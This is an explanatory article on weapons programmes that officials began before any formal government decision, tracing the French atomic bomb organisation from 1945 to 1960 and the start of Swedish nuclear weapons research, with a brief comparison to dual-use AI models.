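# Military programmes begun by officials before any formal government decision, and how they can be detected

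## What does it mean to build a weapon before the government has decided to?

France had an organisation for making an atomic bomb years before April 1958, when its prime minister, Félix Gaillard, signed the order to test one. Driggs (1966), in *Book Reviews*, took that date from Lawrence Scheinman's history of French atomic policy. Ordinarily, ministers choose a weapon, the legislature votes money for it, and engineers then start building. In several countries, though, agency heads, military officers and civil servants have agreed among themselves to begin. Ministers became involved later, sometimes to approve work that was well advanced and sometimes to stop it.

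The best documented cases concern nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate*, counts some thirty-one countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Such a history needs a starting date for each programme, which is hard to fix if the country's cabinet never made a formal decision. A parliament, journalist or foreign intelligence service that waits for evidence of a decision may also wait for years while the work goes on.

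"Subministerial" refers to officials, officers and agency heads who rank below cabinet ministers. A subministerial consensus is an agreement at that level to develop a weapon, or its main parts, before ministers have decided to have it. A formal decision is a recorded choice to build a weapon, made by the body with constitutional authority to make it. A clear example is Britain's decision of 8 January 1947 to make an atomic bomb, which ministers made at a meeting whose minutes are now in print, according to the UK government's *What's the context* (2022). An officer's promise to a laboratory director would not count, because the officer lacks the authority, nor would a prime minister's informal approval if it went unrecorded.

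### Who knew, who authorised and who paid

These cases can be classified by who knew about the work, who authorised it, and who paid for it. Each needs to be established separately, because one is a poor guide to the others.

Widespread ignorance of a weapons programme in a cabinet is weak evidence that officials are acting alone, because the head of government may know about it and not have told other ministers. In Britain, no cabinet or cabinet committee took part in a nuclear decision until Clement Attlee became prime minister in 1945, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. During the war, Winston Churchill treated the bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, as the prime minister's business and refused to consult even the ministers in charge of the army, the navy and the air force.

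Democratic institutions may not prevent officials from starting a weapons programme without their ministers' knowledge. SIPRI's *Governing the Bomb* (2018) sets out Harald Müller's argument that in democracies, divided powers, free media and a parliament with the right to investigate leave governments little room for large secret programmes. Müller is describing a government that hides a programme from everyone else, so his argument does not directly cover officials who leave their own ministers uninformed. The same volume also cites statistical studies in which democracy had a modest or insignificant effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

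Whether a government has formally decided to build a weapon depends on which body has the authority to decide. According to a British Academy chronology, Churchill told a committee of ministers in April 1954 that he would like the full cabinet to authorise a British hydrogen bomb. On 16 June his Defence Policy Committee authorised a programme. When the cabinet discussed the bomb on 7 July, the meeting broke up in disarray, and some ministers complained of a lack of consultation. If the committee had the authority to decide, Britain made a formal decision in June, but if only the cabinet had it, the programme had been under way for at least three weeks by 7 July without one.

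A cabinet can also delegate authority in advance. If it gives an atomic agency a broad mandate for defence research, the agency's officials may sincerely believe that the mandate covers designing a bomb. Robert Dahl, whom SIPRI also discusses, distinguished the delegation of authority from its "alienation", in which elected leaders abandon control to a small group of civilian and military experts. He was writing about the government of nuclear weapons in general, but the distinction is also useful for early starts. Unlike ministers who have delegated authority and know they can take it back, those who have lost it through neglect may not realise it is gone.

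An appropriation is a legislature's vote of funds for a stated purpose. A programme can have plenty of money without one if an agency draws on a general research grant or if leaders bypass the budget altogether, as Israel's did in the late 1950s. The Nautilus Institute's *Israel's NC3 Profile* recounts that David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, bypassed almost all his ministers, the oversight system of the Knesset (Israel's parliament) and the ordinary budget accounting procedures. Few people knew, and the payments were irregular, but the country's leader had ordered the work. The answers to the three questions are therefore very different for Israel than for a country where the irregular payments were the officials' own idea.

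### From study to deployment

A weapon ordinarily starts as a study. Scientists and staff officers work out whether it is feasible and what it would cost, and a minister takes their paper to the cabinet. If the cabinet decides to go ahead, the legislature appropriates the money. Engineers then develop the design into hardware and test it. Deployment comes last, when military units receive the weapon along with trained crews, storage sites and orders for its use.

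Work can begin before it is authorised at nearly every link in this chain. The line between study and development is the easiest to cross, because nobody needs cabinet approval to do calculations, and a thorough enough study of whether a bomb would work contains much of the bomb's design. A reactor takes years to build, so officials who want to keep a weapon possible have a reason to order one long before anybody asks for the weapon, and to prefer a type that suits both civilian and military purposes. *Political Designs*, a history of French reactors, describes how engineers and managers built their own political agendas into their reactor designs. Later in the chain, an air force can specify a bomber with a bay large enough for a bomb that does not yet exist, and a survey team can look for a remote test site while giving another reason for the survey.

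India's nuclear test of May 1974 shows roughly how the steps can overlap. George Perkovich, an authority on the Indian programme, conjectured that support in principle for a device had solidified by late 1971, that concentrated work on the vital components began in spring 1972, and that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, formally approved the final preparations in September 1972. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes his conjecture. If he is right, the component work began about half a year before the formal approval. Gandhi may well have been part of the earlier support in principle, in which case nobody was acting without her knowledge. But a leader who gives formal approval at that stage is deciding about parts that people are already making, and refusing is harder than it would have been a year before. Driggs saw something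 similar in France, where he called Gaillard's order "implicit in programs authorized even earlier".

Scholars disagree about which stage of a programme marks the arrival of a weapon. Jo and Gartzke use two stages, a production programme and then possession. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, use three. For a long time the usual threshold for a nuclear weapon state was a test explosion, but Hymans (2023) describes a drift towards an earlier threshold, the accumulation of enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) for one bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, used to call countries with that much material "virtual" nuclear weapon states. Hymans points out that no authority ever decided on the change. It matters here because an atomic agency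 could accumulate a bomb's worth of plutonium for civilian purposes, with its ministers' full approval, and so cross the earlier threshold without anyone in the cabinet having chosen to build a bomb.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

People use "secret programme" loosely for several different situations. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of work | Invented example | Who authorised it |
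|---|---|---|
| Programme agreed among officials | An atomic agency's director and two generals sign a protocol to design a warhead, and pay for it from the agency's research grant. The cabinet has never discussed it. | Officials and officers, on their own reading of their powers |
| Secret but authorised programme | A prime minister and a defence minister with the power to do so order a warhead, and bury the cost in the budget for naval repairs. | The competent leaders |
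| Hedging | A cabinet approves a plutonium plant and design studies, and puts off the question of a bomb for five years. | The competent leaders, for the means but not the weapon |
| Work in defiance of orders | A cabinet orders a laboratory to stop designing warheads. The director renames the project and carries on. | Nobody; the competent leaders had forbidden it |

From outside, a programme agreed among officials can look exactly like one that leaders ordered in secret, with the same buildings and odd budget lines. Distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the government. The difference should matter a little to a foreign state worried about the bomb, even if that state may not much care. A minister who discovers the officials' programme can stop it without reversing a decision, unlike a prime minister who ordered a bomb in secret and has a policy to defend.

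A country hedges when it develops the ability to make a weapon quickly but puts off the decision to make one. Levite used the idea in *Never Say Never Again* to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states that forecasters feared in the 1960s never appeared. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguished hedging from latency, in which a country acquires relevant technology through peaceful or other military work with no plan for a weapon. They place a "threshold" state at the far end of hedging, about three to six months from a first explosive device once it decides to build one. By their estimate, Japan, which has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s, could probably make nuclear weapons within months, but there is little public evidence that it has active plans for the option.

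A state can hedge in full view of inspectors. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, lists hedging and hiding as separate strategies.

Hedging can be hard to distinguish from a subministerial consensus. Levite and Dalton say that the choices which take a state to the threshold are "not necessarily formal or explicit", so officials who build most of a bomb on their own initiative can plausibly claim that they were hedging on the state's behalf. The claim is sound if the leaders with authority over the weapon knew what the officials were building and chose to leave the last step open. It fails if those leaders did not know, because they had not chosen to postpone anything and the officials had made the choice for them.

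Officials who begin weapons work without permission are defying the government only if an order forbids that work. When an order bans weapons but allows related research, people can honestly disagree about whether it covered a particular project. To prove defiance, an investigator would have to show that the order covered the work and that the people doing it understood this.

### Why dual-use technology makes early starts possible

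A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. Such technology lets officials start work on a weapon before the government has decided to build one, because they can truthfully obtain approval and money for the civilian use and thereby acquire most of what the military use would need.

Plutonium is the classic example of a material with both civilian and military uses. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel, and it can go into new reactor fuel or, if it is of suitable quality, into a bomb. The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under an agreement limiting it to peaceful purposes, as Abraham and Ramana describe. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor on the same condition. India called its test a "peaceful"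 explosion, partly because of where the plutonium came from, according to Abraham and Ramana.

A general AI model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text, images or other data, and can then do many tasks its makers did not program individually. During training, computers run the data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its answers. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run a model. Training runs are usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A model trained to summarise documents for businesses can also summarise intercepted messages. With further training on military data and a connection to the right software, it might help to plan an operation or pick targets.

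Nuclear technology and AI differ in how much work it takes to turn a civilian project into a military one. To make a bomb from civilian fuel, officials need a large, costly separation plant and then have to make the rest of the bomb. Turning a civilian AI model into a military tool may take only a copy of the model, some data and a team of engineers, although making the tool reliable enough for soldiers to use could take far longer. In both cases, officials can ask ministers for the expensive part, the reactor or the computers, without mentioning a weapon.

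Dual-use technology does not push every state that has it towards weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear energy programmes raise a state's technical capacity to build a bomb but argues that they also bring political restraints, including a greater chance that a parallel weapons programme will be discovered. A civilian reactor alone is therefore poor evidence that officials are preparing a weapon. It does mean, however, that they need not ask ministers to approve a bomb when the spending is largest.

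### What a missing record can mean

If a historian searches a government's papers and finds no record of a decision to build a weapon, the government may never have made one. Leaders may also have made the decision aloud without anyone writing it down, or the record may be in an archive that the historian cannot enter.

Israel illustrates the last two possibilities together. Shalheveth Freier headed the country's nuclear agency when war broke out in October 1973. He told Avner Cohen, a longtime historian of the Israeli programme, that he then ordered his subordinates to stop communicating with anyone in writing, according to Cohen's account on the website of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The agency's archives remain sealed, and the United States generally does not release documents that would confirm American knowledge of Israeli weapons. We would therefore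 expect to find no record of a decision whether or not Israel's leaders made one, so the lack of a record is very weak evidence that they decided nothing.

Elsewhere the gap in the archival evidence is smaller, and it can shrink. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a working paper on India's nuclear choices between 1973 and 1976, attributes the long argument over the purpose of the 1974 test to a lack of such evidence, and draws on newly available papers from the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library. According to the Ministère de la Défense, France abolished its general thirty-year wait for public records in 2008, except for documents that touch on legally protected secrets. But the bill that led to the reform, as quoted in Robin des Bois' *Open letter about a secret* (2008), barred access to any archive whose release could help someone design or make a nuclear weapon. The French government has since told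 the Assemblée nationale that most of its archives on the Polynesian nuclear tests are open and that very few documents remain closed. Those archives concern the tests, though, and a file on who first agreed to build a bomb could easily mix politics with design details that the state has good reason to keep secret. Although much of the history is in print, published dates for France's decision range from 1954, when the Mendès France government launched the programme according to CEA's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), to early 1958, the date given in *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*.

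Some kinds of evidence are stronger than the absence of a recorded decision. If officials or ministers were still asking for a decision on a given date, they probably did not have one. Churchill's wish in April 1954 for the full cabinet to authorise the hydrogen bomb is good evidence that it had not yet done so. A paper that refers to an earlier approval suggests that a decision had been made, even if the record of the approval is lost. Contracts and payments can show whose budget paid for the work and when it began, often to the month, but not whether anyone in the cabinet knew what the money was for.

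## How did France build a bomb organisation before it had decided on a bomb?

Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), France's atomic energy commission, on 18 October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima. The founding ordinance assigned it research into atomic energy for science, industry and national defence. The CEA answered directly to the prime minister and had unusual freedom over its administration and money. Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, traces it to a few scientific and technical experts who worked in strict secrecy. They conceived the commission, drafted the legal text and then managed it, without interference from ministers or parliament.

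The ordinance's mention of defence did not settle whether the CEA was to build a bomb. De Gaulle told a press conference in April 1954 that France should be an atomic power and that he had created the CEA for that reason. By then he was out of office and attacking a treaty that would have prevented France from becoming one, so his remark is better evidence of what he wanted in 1954 than of what he ordered in 1945. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the CEA's first high commissioner, directed its science. He was a Nobel laureate and a Communist who opposed making atomic bombs. Almost all his scientists also opposed military work, according to Journé's *France's Nuclear Stance*. He led the organisation jointly with an administrator general, who handled its finances and management.

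The government dismissed Joliot-Curie in April 1950 because of his ties to the Communist Party. In 1951 Francis Perrin, another physicist, became high commissioner, and Pierre Guillaumat became administrator general. Perrin disliked the idea of military work, but Guillaumat wanted France to be free to do it. Guillaumat kept his post until 1958, longer than any prime minister of the period.

### The plutonium plan of 1952

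Plutonium became the CEA's main business through a plan for civilian power, sponsored by Félix Gaillard. He was a young deputy when Bertrand Goldschmidt, a CEA chemist, interested him in atomic questions in 1949, and he became the junior minister responsible for the CEA in 1951. He told its researchers that their budget would be safe only if they could show that industrial uses were close.

Li (2022), in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb*, describes the technical choices that came next. The CEA had to choose between plutonium and enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural share of the kind of uranium that splits easily. Enrichment needed a separation plant that the government was unlikely to pay for, and more natural uranium than France was mining. But Goldschmidt had learned to extract plutonium while working in Canada during the war. The reactor to make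 the plutonium needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Heavy water was too expensive in the quantities a large reactor would need, so the CEA chose graphite.

By November 1951 the CEA had a plan for one reactor that would make 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, a second twice as powerful, and a chemical plant able to separate at least 45 kilograms a year from the used fuel. Perrin had objected in July to plutonium-producing reactors because the armed forces might use the plutonium, but the CEA went ahead. It estimated the total cost, including mines and salaries, at 42.85 billion francs. On 3 July 1952 the National Assembly granted 37.7 billion over five years. The CEA's proposal did not mention military uses, but Li points out that 45 kilograms would have been enough for five or six bombs by the end of the decade.

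Li also says that military uses did not come up in the parliamentary discussion, but they did. In a history of its own work, the CEA's military applications division (CEA/DAM, 2025) quotes Gaillard's answer that same day to a Communist amendment that would have forbidden France to make nuclear weapons. He said it would be odd for France to deny itself such weapons on principle when so many countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain were making weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly rejected the amendment by a large majority.

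The deputies therefore knew of the military possibility and publicly chose to leave it open, which is close to hedging. They had not voted for a bomb, but an official who wanted one could take some comfort from the fact that they had just had the chance to rule it out and had declined.

Li argues that the bomb hardly influenced the choice of reactor, because the civilian programme needed plutonium for its own reasons and the weapon benefited later. According to the Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020), however, Guillaumat had the first reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, built from 1954 to make plutonium of military quality, on a proposal from the physicist Yves Rocard. A CEA physicist, in *Les choix techniques du nucléaire français* (2019), also finds a plain link between civil and military work in French reactor technology up to 1970. CEA/DAM says that in 1952 it was too early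 to commit to a military direction, because both kinds of work began with the same steps. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, since people could back the same reactor for different reasons without having to settle which reason was the real one.

Guillaumat also tried to prevent international commitments from ruling out a French bomb. The French government had signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year. The first reactor in the 1952 plan was to make thirty times as much. CEA/DAM credits Guillaumat with leading the opposition to this limit, and later to the controls proposed for Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The defence treaty never came into force, for reasons that went well beyond plutonium. If CEA/DAM is right, Guillaumat was making policy, because he headed an agency and campaigned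 against his own government's treaty. But CEA/DAM grew out of the organisation he led and may overstate his role.

### The meeting of 26 December 1954

By 1950, military engineers in the defence ministry's Explosives Department had begun studying how to trigger a nuclear explosion, according to Pierre Billaud, a physicist who joined the bomb project in 1954 and later wrote an article about it with Journé. In March 1954 General Paul Ely, the chief of staff of the armed forces, told the defence minister, René Pleven, that nuclear potential had become a decisive test of a great power. Pierre Mendès France formed a government in June, shortly after France's defeat at Diên Biên Phu in Indochina.

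That autumn his government created two bodies. A high commission was meant to coordinate a future military programme, but it never met. A committee on nuclear explosives was very active under General Jean Crépin, the permanent secretary general for national defence. Rocard, for the CEA, and Paul Chanson, an engineer for the armed forces, wrote the committee's plan, which Mendès France received on 24 December. They asked for two more reactors that could make 70 to 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, a bureau attached to the CEA to run the scientific teams, a test centre in the Sahara, and a permanent network for detecting nuclear tests.

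Mendès France called the senior people concerned to a meeting at the foreign ministry two days later. CEA/DAM gives the three conclusions:

1. The decision must be taken to launch programmes for making nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines.
2. The decision on weapons would remain secret.
3. The defence minister would present a draft decision to the Council of Ministers, the French cabinet.

Agreeing that a decision was needed, and arranging for the cabinet to make it, did not amount to a decision. Mendès France's government fell in February 1955 without having formally made one, as CEA/DAM acknowledges. CEA/DAM also doubts that the Council of Ministers was the right place for such a subject. A full cabinet is indeed a poor place to keep a secret, but Mendès France had evidently intended to take the matter there.

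Two or three days after its prime minister had agreed that a bomb still needed cabinet approval, France created the Bureau of General Studies, a secret unit of the CEA, to design and make a nuclear device. Li dates the bureau's creation to 28 December, and CEA/DAM dates it to the 29th.

Mendès France knew about this work and took part in it. He set up the committee, read its plan and chaired the meeting, and his government approved the bureau. But most of his ministers were left out, and a professor and an engineer had written the proposal he received.

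### Money, land and staff in 1955

The bureau began with five employees. Its head was Colonel Albert Buchalet, whom Guillaumat had known in the Free French intelligence service during the war. To keep its work secret, the bureau could not use the CEA's existing laboratories, so in 1955 it acquired an estate with a small château at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 35 kilometres south of Paris. The SDECE, the French foreign intelligence service, supplied the money, and the buyers used a cover story. The site's name, B III, also helped disguise it, because the CEA already had civilian centres nearby called B I and B II. An auditor of the CEA's accounts that year would probably have found no purchase of land for a weapons laboratory.

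The intelligence service paid for an estate, but a bomb needed far more. On 20 May 1955, under the next prime minister, Edgar Faure, two members of the government signed a protocol between the CEA and the armed forces. They were General Pierre Koenig, the defence minister, and Gaston Palewski, who was responsible for the CEA. CEA/DAM names a third signatory, Gilbert Jules, for the finance ministry, which, if correct, means that someone there also knew of the protocol.

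The protocol, which covered 1955 to 1957, provided for a third graphite reactor, a plant to extract plutonium and a nuclear-powered ship, with 20 billion francs from the defence ministry's budget. According to CEA/DAM, a secret decree issued the same day launched a 100-billion-franc plan for the military applications of atomic energy. That was more than two and a half times what parliament had granted in 1952 for the whole five-year plan. Li says the 100 billion francs were part of the protocol itself. In both accounts, ministers committed a very large sum to military atomic work without a public vote on its purpose.

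The protocol also ended a dispute between agencies. The defence ministry's armaments directorate had always wanted technical control of nuclear weapons, and Billaud describes it as in direct competition, even confrontation, with the CEA. Koenig and Palewski explicitly gave the responsibility to the CEA. Journé says the same and adds that the protocol allowed the defence ministry to transfer money secretly to the CEA. Billaud and Journé wrote together, so their accounts are not independent, but both fit CEA/DAM's figures. The Explosives Department was keener to cooperate than the armaments directorate. On 3 June it signed a five-year agreement with the CEA to set up a research centre in an old fort at Vaujours, north-east of Paris, which gave the bureau a second site and staff who already understood explosives.

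Officials always presented the work as "studies", according to Journé, and only the prime minister and a handful of others knew its real state. She also says that no head of government had made a firm decision, although the necessary facilities were being built. The government could still say that France was only studying the question, even though ministers had made an agency responsible for developing nuclear weapons and a secret decree had provided the money.

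### The lunch of June 1956

A year later the bureau's future depended partly on the Euratom treaty, which France was negotiating. Under the original scheme, a member state would have needed the agreement of the others before starting a bomb programme. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister early in 1956, did not at first want France to be an atomic power, but his defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, did.

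The diplomatic documents published by the Ministère des Affaires étrangères (1988) include the record of a lunch on 25 June 1956 at which the two camps met. Maurice Faure, the junior foreign minister who led the French delegation in the Euratom talks, hosted it. His guests included Robert Marjolin, a General Lavaud, Colonel Buchalet and the law professor Georges Vedel. They met to discuss a letter from the defence minister to the foreign minister, Christian Pineau, about the military use of nuclear energy.

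Buchalet gave two reasons why the defence ministry had changed its position on Euratom. First, the military feared that Euratom would accept strict conditions like those in a Franco-American nuclear agreement and the draft statute of the planned international atomic agency, and that member states would then be unable to regain their freedom to make weapons after an initial waiting period. Second, he said, the war in Algeria had completely disorganised the French units previously stationed in Germany for NATO, and France could not rebuild them without immediate decisions about their atomic weapons.

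The defence ministry wanted more than a written promise. It seemed to want France to begin a programme at once, so that a military programme would certainly be possible five years later. Faure and Vedel replied that the treaty could guarantee France's freedom, but that how France used it was a separate matter. Faure called it unacceptable for the ministry to demand immediate funding as a condition of its support, because only parliament and the government could decide on spending.

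Faure's reply was correct constitutional doctrine, but he gave it to Buchalet, whose secret bureau had been working for more than a year. Under the 1955 decree, 100 billion francs were already available for military atomic work. Faure may not have known this, or he may have known and kept to the official line in front of a note-taker. The record does not show which. It lists Buchalet only by rank and has him speaking for the defence ministry, although the bureau he ran belonged to the CEA.

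In June 1956 Buchalet was still asking for a decision to arm French forces with atomic weapons, and he was better placed than almost anyone to know whether France had already made one.

The guests came close to a compromise under which France would accept a ban on making nuclear weapons for three or four years. After that, it could make them without anyone's consent and without diplomatic or technical obstacles. A ban starting that summer would have ended in 1959 or 1960. The first French bomb exploded in February 1960, so the ban would have delayed the bureau little, provided that nobody counted its preparations as manufacture.

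On 10 July, a fortnight after the lunch, the defence minister, Bourgès-Maunoury, argued openly for a bomb during the National Assembly's Euratom debate. He said that for a nation like France the atomic weapon was defensive and economical, but he did not tell deputies that a bureau was already designing one.

### From Suez to the Sahara

In the autumn of 1956 France and Britain sent troops against Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union threatened France with an atomic response. The expedition failed. Bourgès-Maunoury had been trying throughout the year to persuade Mollet to support building a bomb, and Mollet came to agree.

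On 30 November Bourgès-Maunoury and Georges Guille, a junior minister in the prime minister's office, signed a second protocol, for 1957 to 1961. Under it, the CEA would make a prototype weapon, produce enriched uranium and carry out test explosions, while the armed forces would provide the logistics. Unlike the 1955 protocol, which listed reactors and plants, this was recognisably a plan for a bomb. Journé calls the protocol the result of a "real, but still secret" political decision.

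According to CEA/DAM's summary of the protocol, the CEA makes the prototype *sur décision du Gouvernement* ("on the government's decision"). This could mean that the government had already decided, or that the CEA was to act once it did.

The organisation grew quickly after that. In December a joint committee under the chief of the defence staff began to coordinate all the military atomic work. The bureau became the Department of New Techniques in February 1957, and Billaud recalls that 600 people soon worked for it. In March the CEA and the ministry added a joint group for the tests. Buchalet did not want large quantities of explosives, or several kilograms of plutonium, close to Paris, so the department acquired 500 hectares near Reims in 1957 for tests with explosives and 175 hectares at Valduc, in a thinly populated part of Burgundy, for work with plutonium. Surveyors had been looking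 for a test site since the end of 1956, and in July 1957 the government chose Reggane, an oasis in the Algerian Sahara.

The number of French people who knew about the programme must have grown considerably by this stage, if only because hundreds of scientists had to know roughly what they were making. The political risk of discovery was also falling. American intelligence judged that by May 1957 most French parties regarded nuclear weapons as necessary to the country's independence.

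Gaillard, the sponsor of the 1952 plan, was prime minister by the time the preparations needed a date. On 11 April 1958 he ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready for a first series of test explosions from the first quarter of 1960, if the government ordered them. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the decision on 22 July. According to Journé, de Gaulle also gave the bomb a high priority in public, which ended the clandestine period. In September the department became the Direction des applications militaires, the division that still makes French warheads.

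Each of these leaders inherited work that was already under way. When Gaillard signed, the plutonium plant at Marcoule had been in service for three months, and the armed forces already had a special command for the tests under General Charles Ailleret. The plant began supplying plutonium to the bomb makers in November 1958. They exploded their first device at Reggane on 13 February 1960, with a force of about 65,000 tonnes of TNT, four times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

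### Three dates for one decision

Each of the competing dates for France's decision is supported by a document. The case for 1954, the date chosen in the CEA's conference volume, rests on Mendès France's meeting and the bureau that followed it. Mongin's doctoral thesis, *The Genesis of the French nuclear armament 1945-1958* (1991), places the politicians' decision no earlier than 1954 and stresses that they refused to give the programme to the armed forces. In Mongin's account, politicians therefore chose who would be in charge as well as ratifying what the experts wanted.

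Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, describes a gradual choice. He thinks that competition among allies did more to produce it than the threat from an enemy, and that the decision became clearer after Suez. The governments of the Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that lasted until 1958, wanted a united Europe, reconciliation with Germany, a French Algeria and the bomb. In his account, these aims contradicted one another until de Gaulle took power, and production of the weapon was then approved. Journé is more definite about 1956, based on the November protocol. The case for 1958 rests on Gaillard's order, the first of these papers in which a prime minister set a date for a test.

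| Date | What leaders agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 1954 | A decision to launch a weapons programme must be taken, in secret | The cabinet's approval, which Mendès France's government never gave |
| 30 November 1956 | The CEA will make and test a prototype, and the armed forces will support it | The date of a test and, on one reading, the go-ahead for the prototype |
| 11 April 1958 | The CEA and the armed forces must be ready to test from early 1960 | The government's order to explode the device |

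Of the three dates, 1954 is the weakest for a formal decision, because the meeting concluded that a decision was still needed, but it is a good date for the start of the organisation. The choice between 1956 and 1958 depends on who had the power to commit the French state. Two members of the government acting with the prime minister's support may have been enough, which would make the date November 1956. If the prime minister had to give the order himself, it was April 1958. CEA/DAM mentions no approval by the full Council of Ministers, though it would have had every reason to mention one.

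The 1954 date also calls for some caution because of who promotes it. A bomb launched by a prime minister looks better in an agency's history than one begun by its officials. Vaïsse led the group of French historians who did the pioneering work on the subject, and Mongin was his doctoral student. Li reports that a 2022 thesis by Cooper accuses the group of defending the official French line in its research. The December 1954 meeting did take place, but this possible bias is a reason to read the meeting's conclusions closely before calling them a decision.

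### Officials or ministers?

Lawrence Scheinman, the American historian whose book Driggs reviewed, would probably not have expected to find a clear date for the decision. He argued that elected politicians chiefly determined atomic policy in Britain and the United States, but not in France, where governments fell too often. The CEA's appointed officers and other permanent mid-level administrators stayed in place and could make the policy they were supposed to carry out. The main fights took place inside the CEA, and each side enlisted ministers and deputies for support, especially in the fight over peaceful and military uses.

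Much of the record fits the view that officials drove the project. Six prime ministers dealt with it between December 1954 and July 1958, while Guillaumat ran the atomic energy commission (CEA) for nearly all of that time and Buchalet headed the bomb organisation from 1955 until 1960. Gaillard's political work on atomic energy began with a briefing from a CEA chemist. The plan that Mendès France took into his meeting came from a committee of experts, and the high commission that might have supervised them never met.

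The best test of the thesis is the first half of 1956, when the prime minister, Mollet, did not want the bomb. If policy had followed his wishes, someone should have slowed or stopped the work at Bruyères-le-Châtel, where construction had begun in December 1955. Instead it continued, and by July 1956 Billaud's physicists were moving into the site and installing a particle accelerator in a temporary building. They were not defying Mollet, since the 1955 protocol was still in force and he seems never to have cancelled it. The protocol, which two ministers of an earlier government had signed, was enough to keep the project going until he changed his mind.

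Mongin's later work with Marcel Duval, which Li summarises, explains the same continuity differently. They argue that successive governments kept the programme going because they shared the aim of keeping France among the great powers. On this view, officials provided memory and skill, while politicians provided the purpose. This explains the period after Suez well, but it is less convincing for the years when prime ministers avoided a firm decision and one of them opposed the bomb.

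Driggs made a similar division in 1966. He thought Scheinman had proved his case quite successfully for the period before 1956, and noted that Scheinman himself admitted that most parliamentary groups favoured a French nuclear force by 1956 at the latest. Scheinman was writing within five years of the first test, about two decades before the 1984 conference that, according to the CEA volume, opened up the archives and testimony. Ministers have a larger part in the protocols and the conclusions of December 1954 than his thesis suggests.

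"Subministerial" therefore describes only part of the French story. It fits the years up to late 1954, when engineers and CEA officials studied the bomb, chose a plutonium route that could lead to one and successfully opposed a treaty limit that would have prevented it. It also fits much of Buchalet's later work, with its borrowed money and disguised laboratory. But it does not fit the agreements that funded the programme, which Koenig and Palewski signed in 1955 and Bourgès-Maunoury and Guille signed in 1956, with the knowledge of prime ministers. From May 1955 at the latest, France had something closer to a secret but authorised programme, although ministers had authorised it piecemeal and did not decide to have the bomb for at least another eighteen months.

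## How did Swedish weapons research continue after it was limited to protection?

In July 1958, Sweden's parliament approved money for research into protection against nuclear weapons and ruled out work aimed directly at designing them. By then the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) had been studying how to make a bomb for almost thirteen years. Much of that work continued after the vote. A journalist, a government lawyer and a historian have since each reached a different conclusion about whether it was legitimate.

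The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) commissioned the historian Thomas Jonter to go through the archives. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) dates the start to 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima. That day a representative of the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces, asked FOA for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. The Supreme Commander also applied to the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons, and asked it not to tie the funds to any particular subject. Parliament granted 1.625 million kronor.

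Officers and scientists started the nuclear weapons studies, but ministers soon learned of them and funded them. In its secret application for 1946–47, FOA called the bomb an urgent research task, and the government earmarked 1.21 million kronor for atomic energy. By the summer of 1946, FOA counted 27 of its own researchers and 27 outsiders working on nuclear weapons.

### One set of reactors for two purposes

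In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors for a bomb and getting civilian nuclear energy as a by-product.

In 1947 the state founded AB Atomenergi (AE), a company to develop civilian nuclear energy. The state held four-sevenths of the shares, and 24 industrial companies held the rest. In December 1949 FOA and AE agreed to divide the work between defence and industry, share their results in confidence and do paid research for each other. The government approved the agreement in September 1950. *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002) adds that AE hired most of FOA's nuclear physicists in July 1950. FOA kept responsibility for the weapon itself, while AE was to work out how to produce plutonium fit for weapons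 and how to obtain heavy water from a supplier that would not insist on inspections.

Heavy water was central to the plan because heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, which Sweden had in its shale. Lindström (1991), in *Hela nationens tacksamhet*, follows the policy up to 1956, when parliament launched the "Swedish line", a large programme of heavy-water reactors built in Sweden and run on domestic fuel. AE hoped to have five or six within ten years. In normal operation the reactors would supply heat and electricity, but with some changes they could also yield plutonium for bombs.

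Sweden had good civilian reasons for this plan, including the wish to depend less on imported oil. But self-sufficiency also meant that no foreign supplier would have a right to check what Sweden did with its plutonium. As in France, people could back the same reactors for civilian or military reasons.

### The vote of July 1958

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and researchers knew of the plans. That year the Supreme Commander publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. *The Development of a Latent Capability to Produce Nuclear Weapons, 1945–59*, a chapter of Jonter's later book *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, covers the armed forces' strategy for winning over politicians. The strategy worked poorly on the governing Social Democrats. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had favoured a Swedish bomb, but his party and his government split over it.

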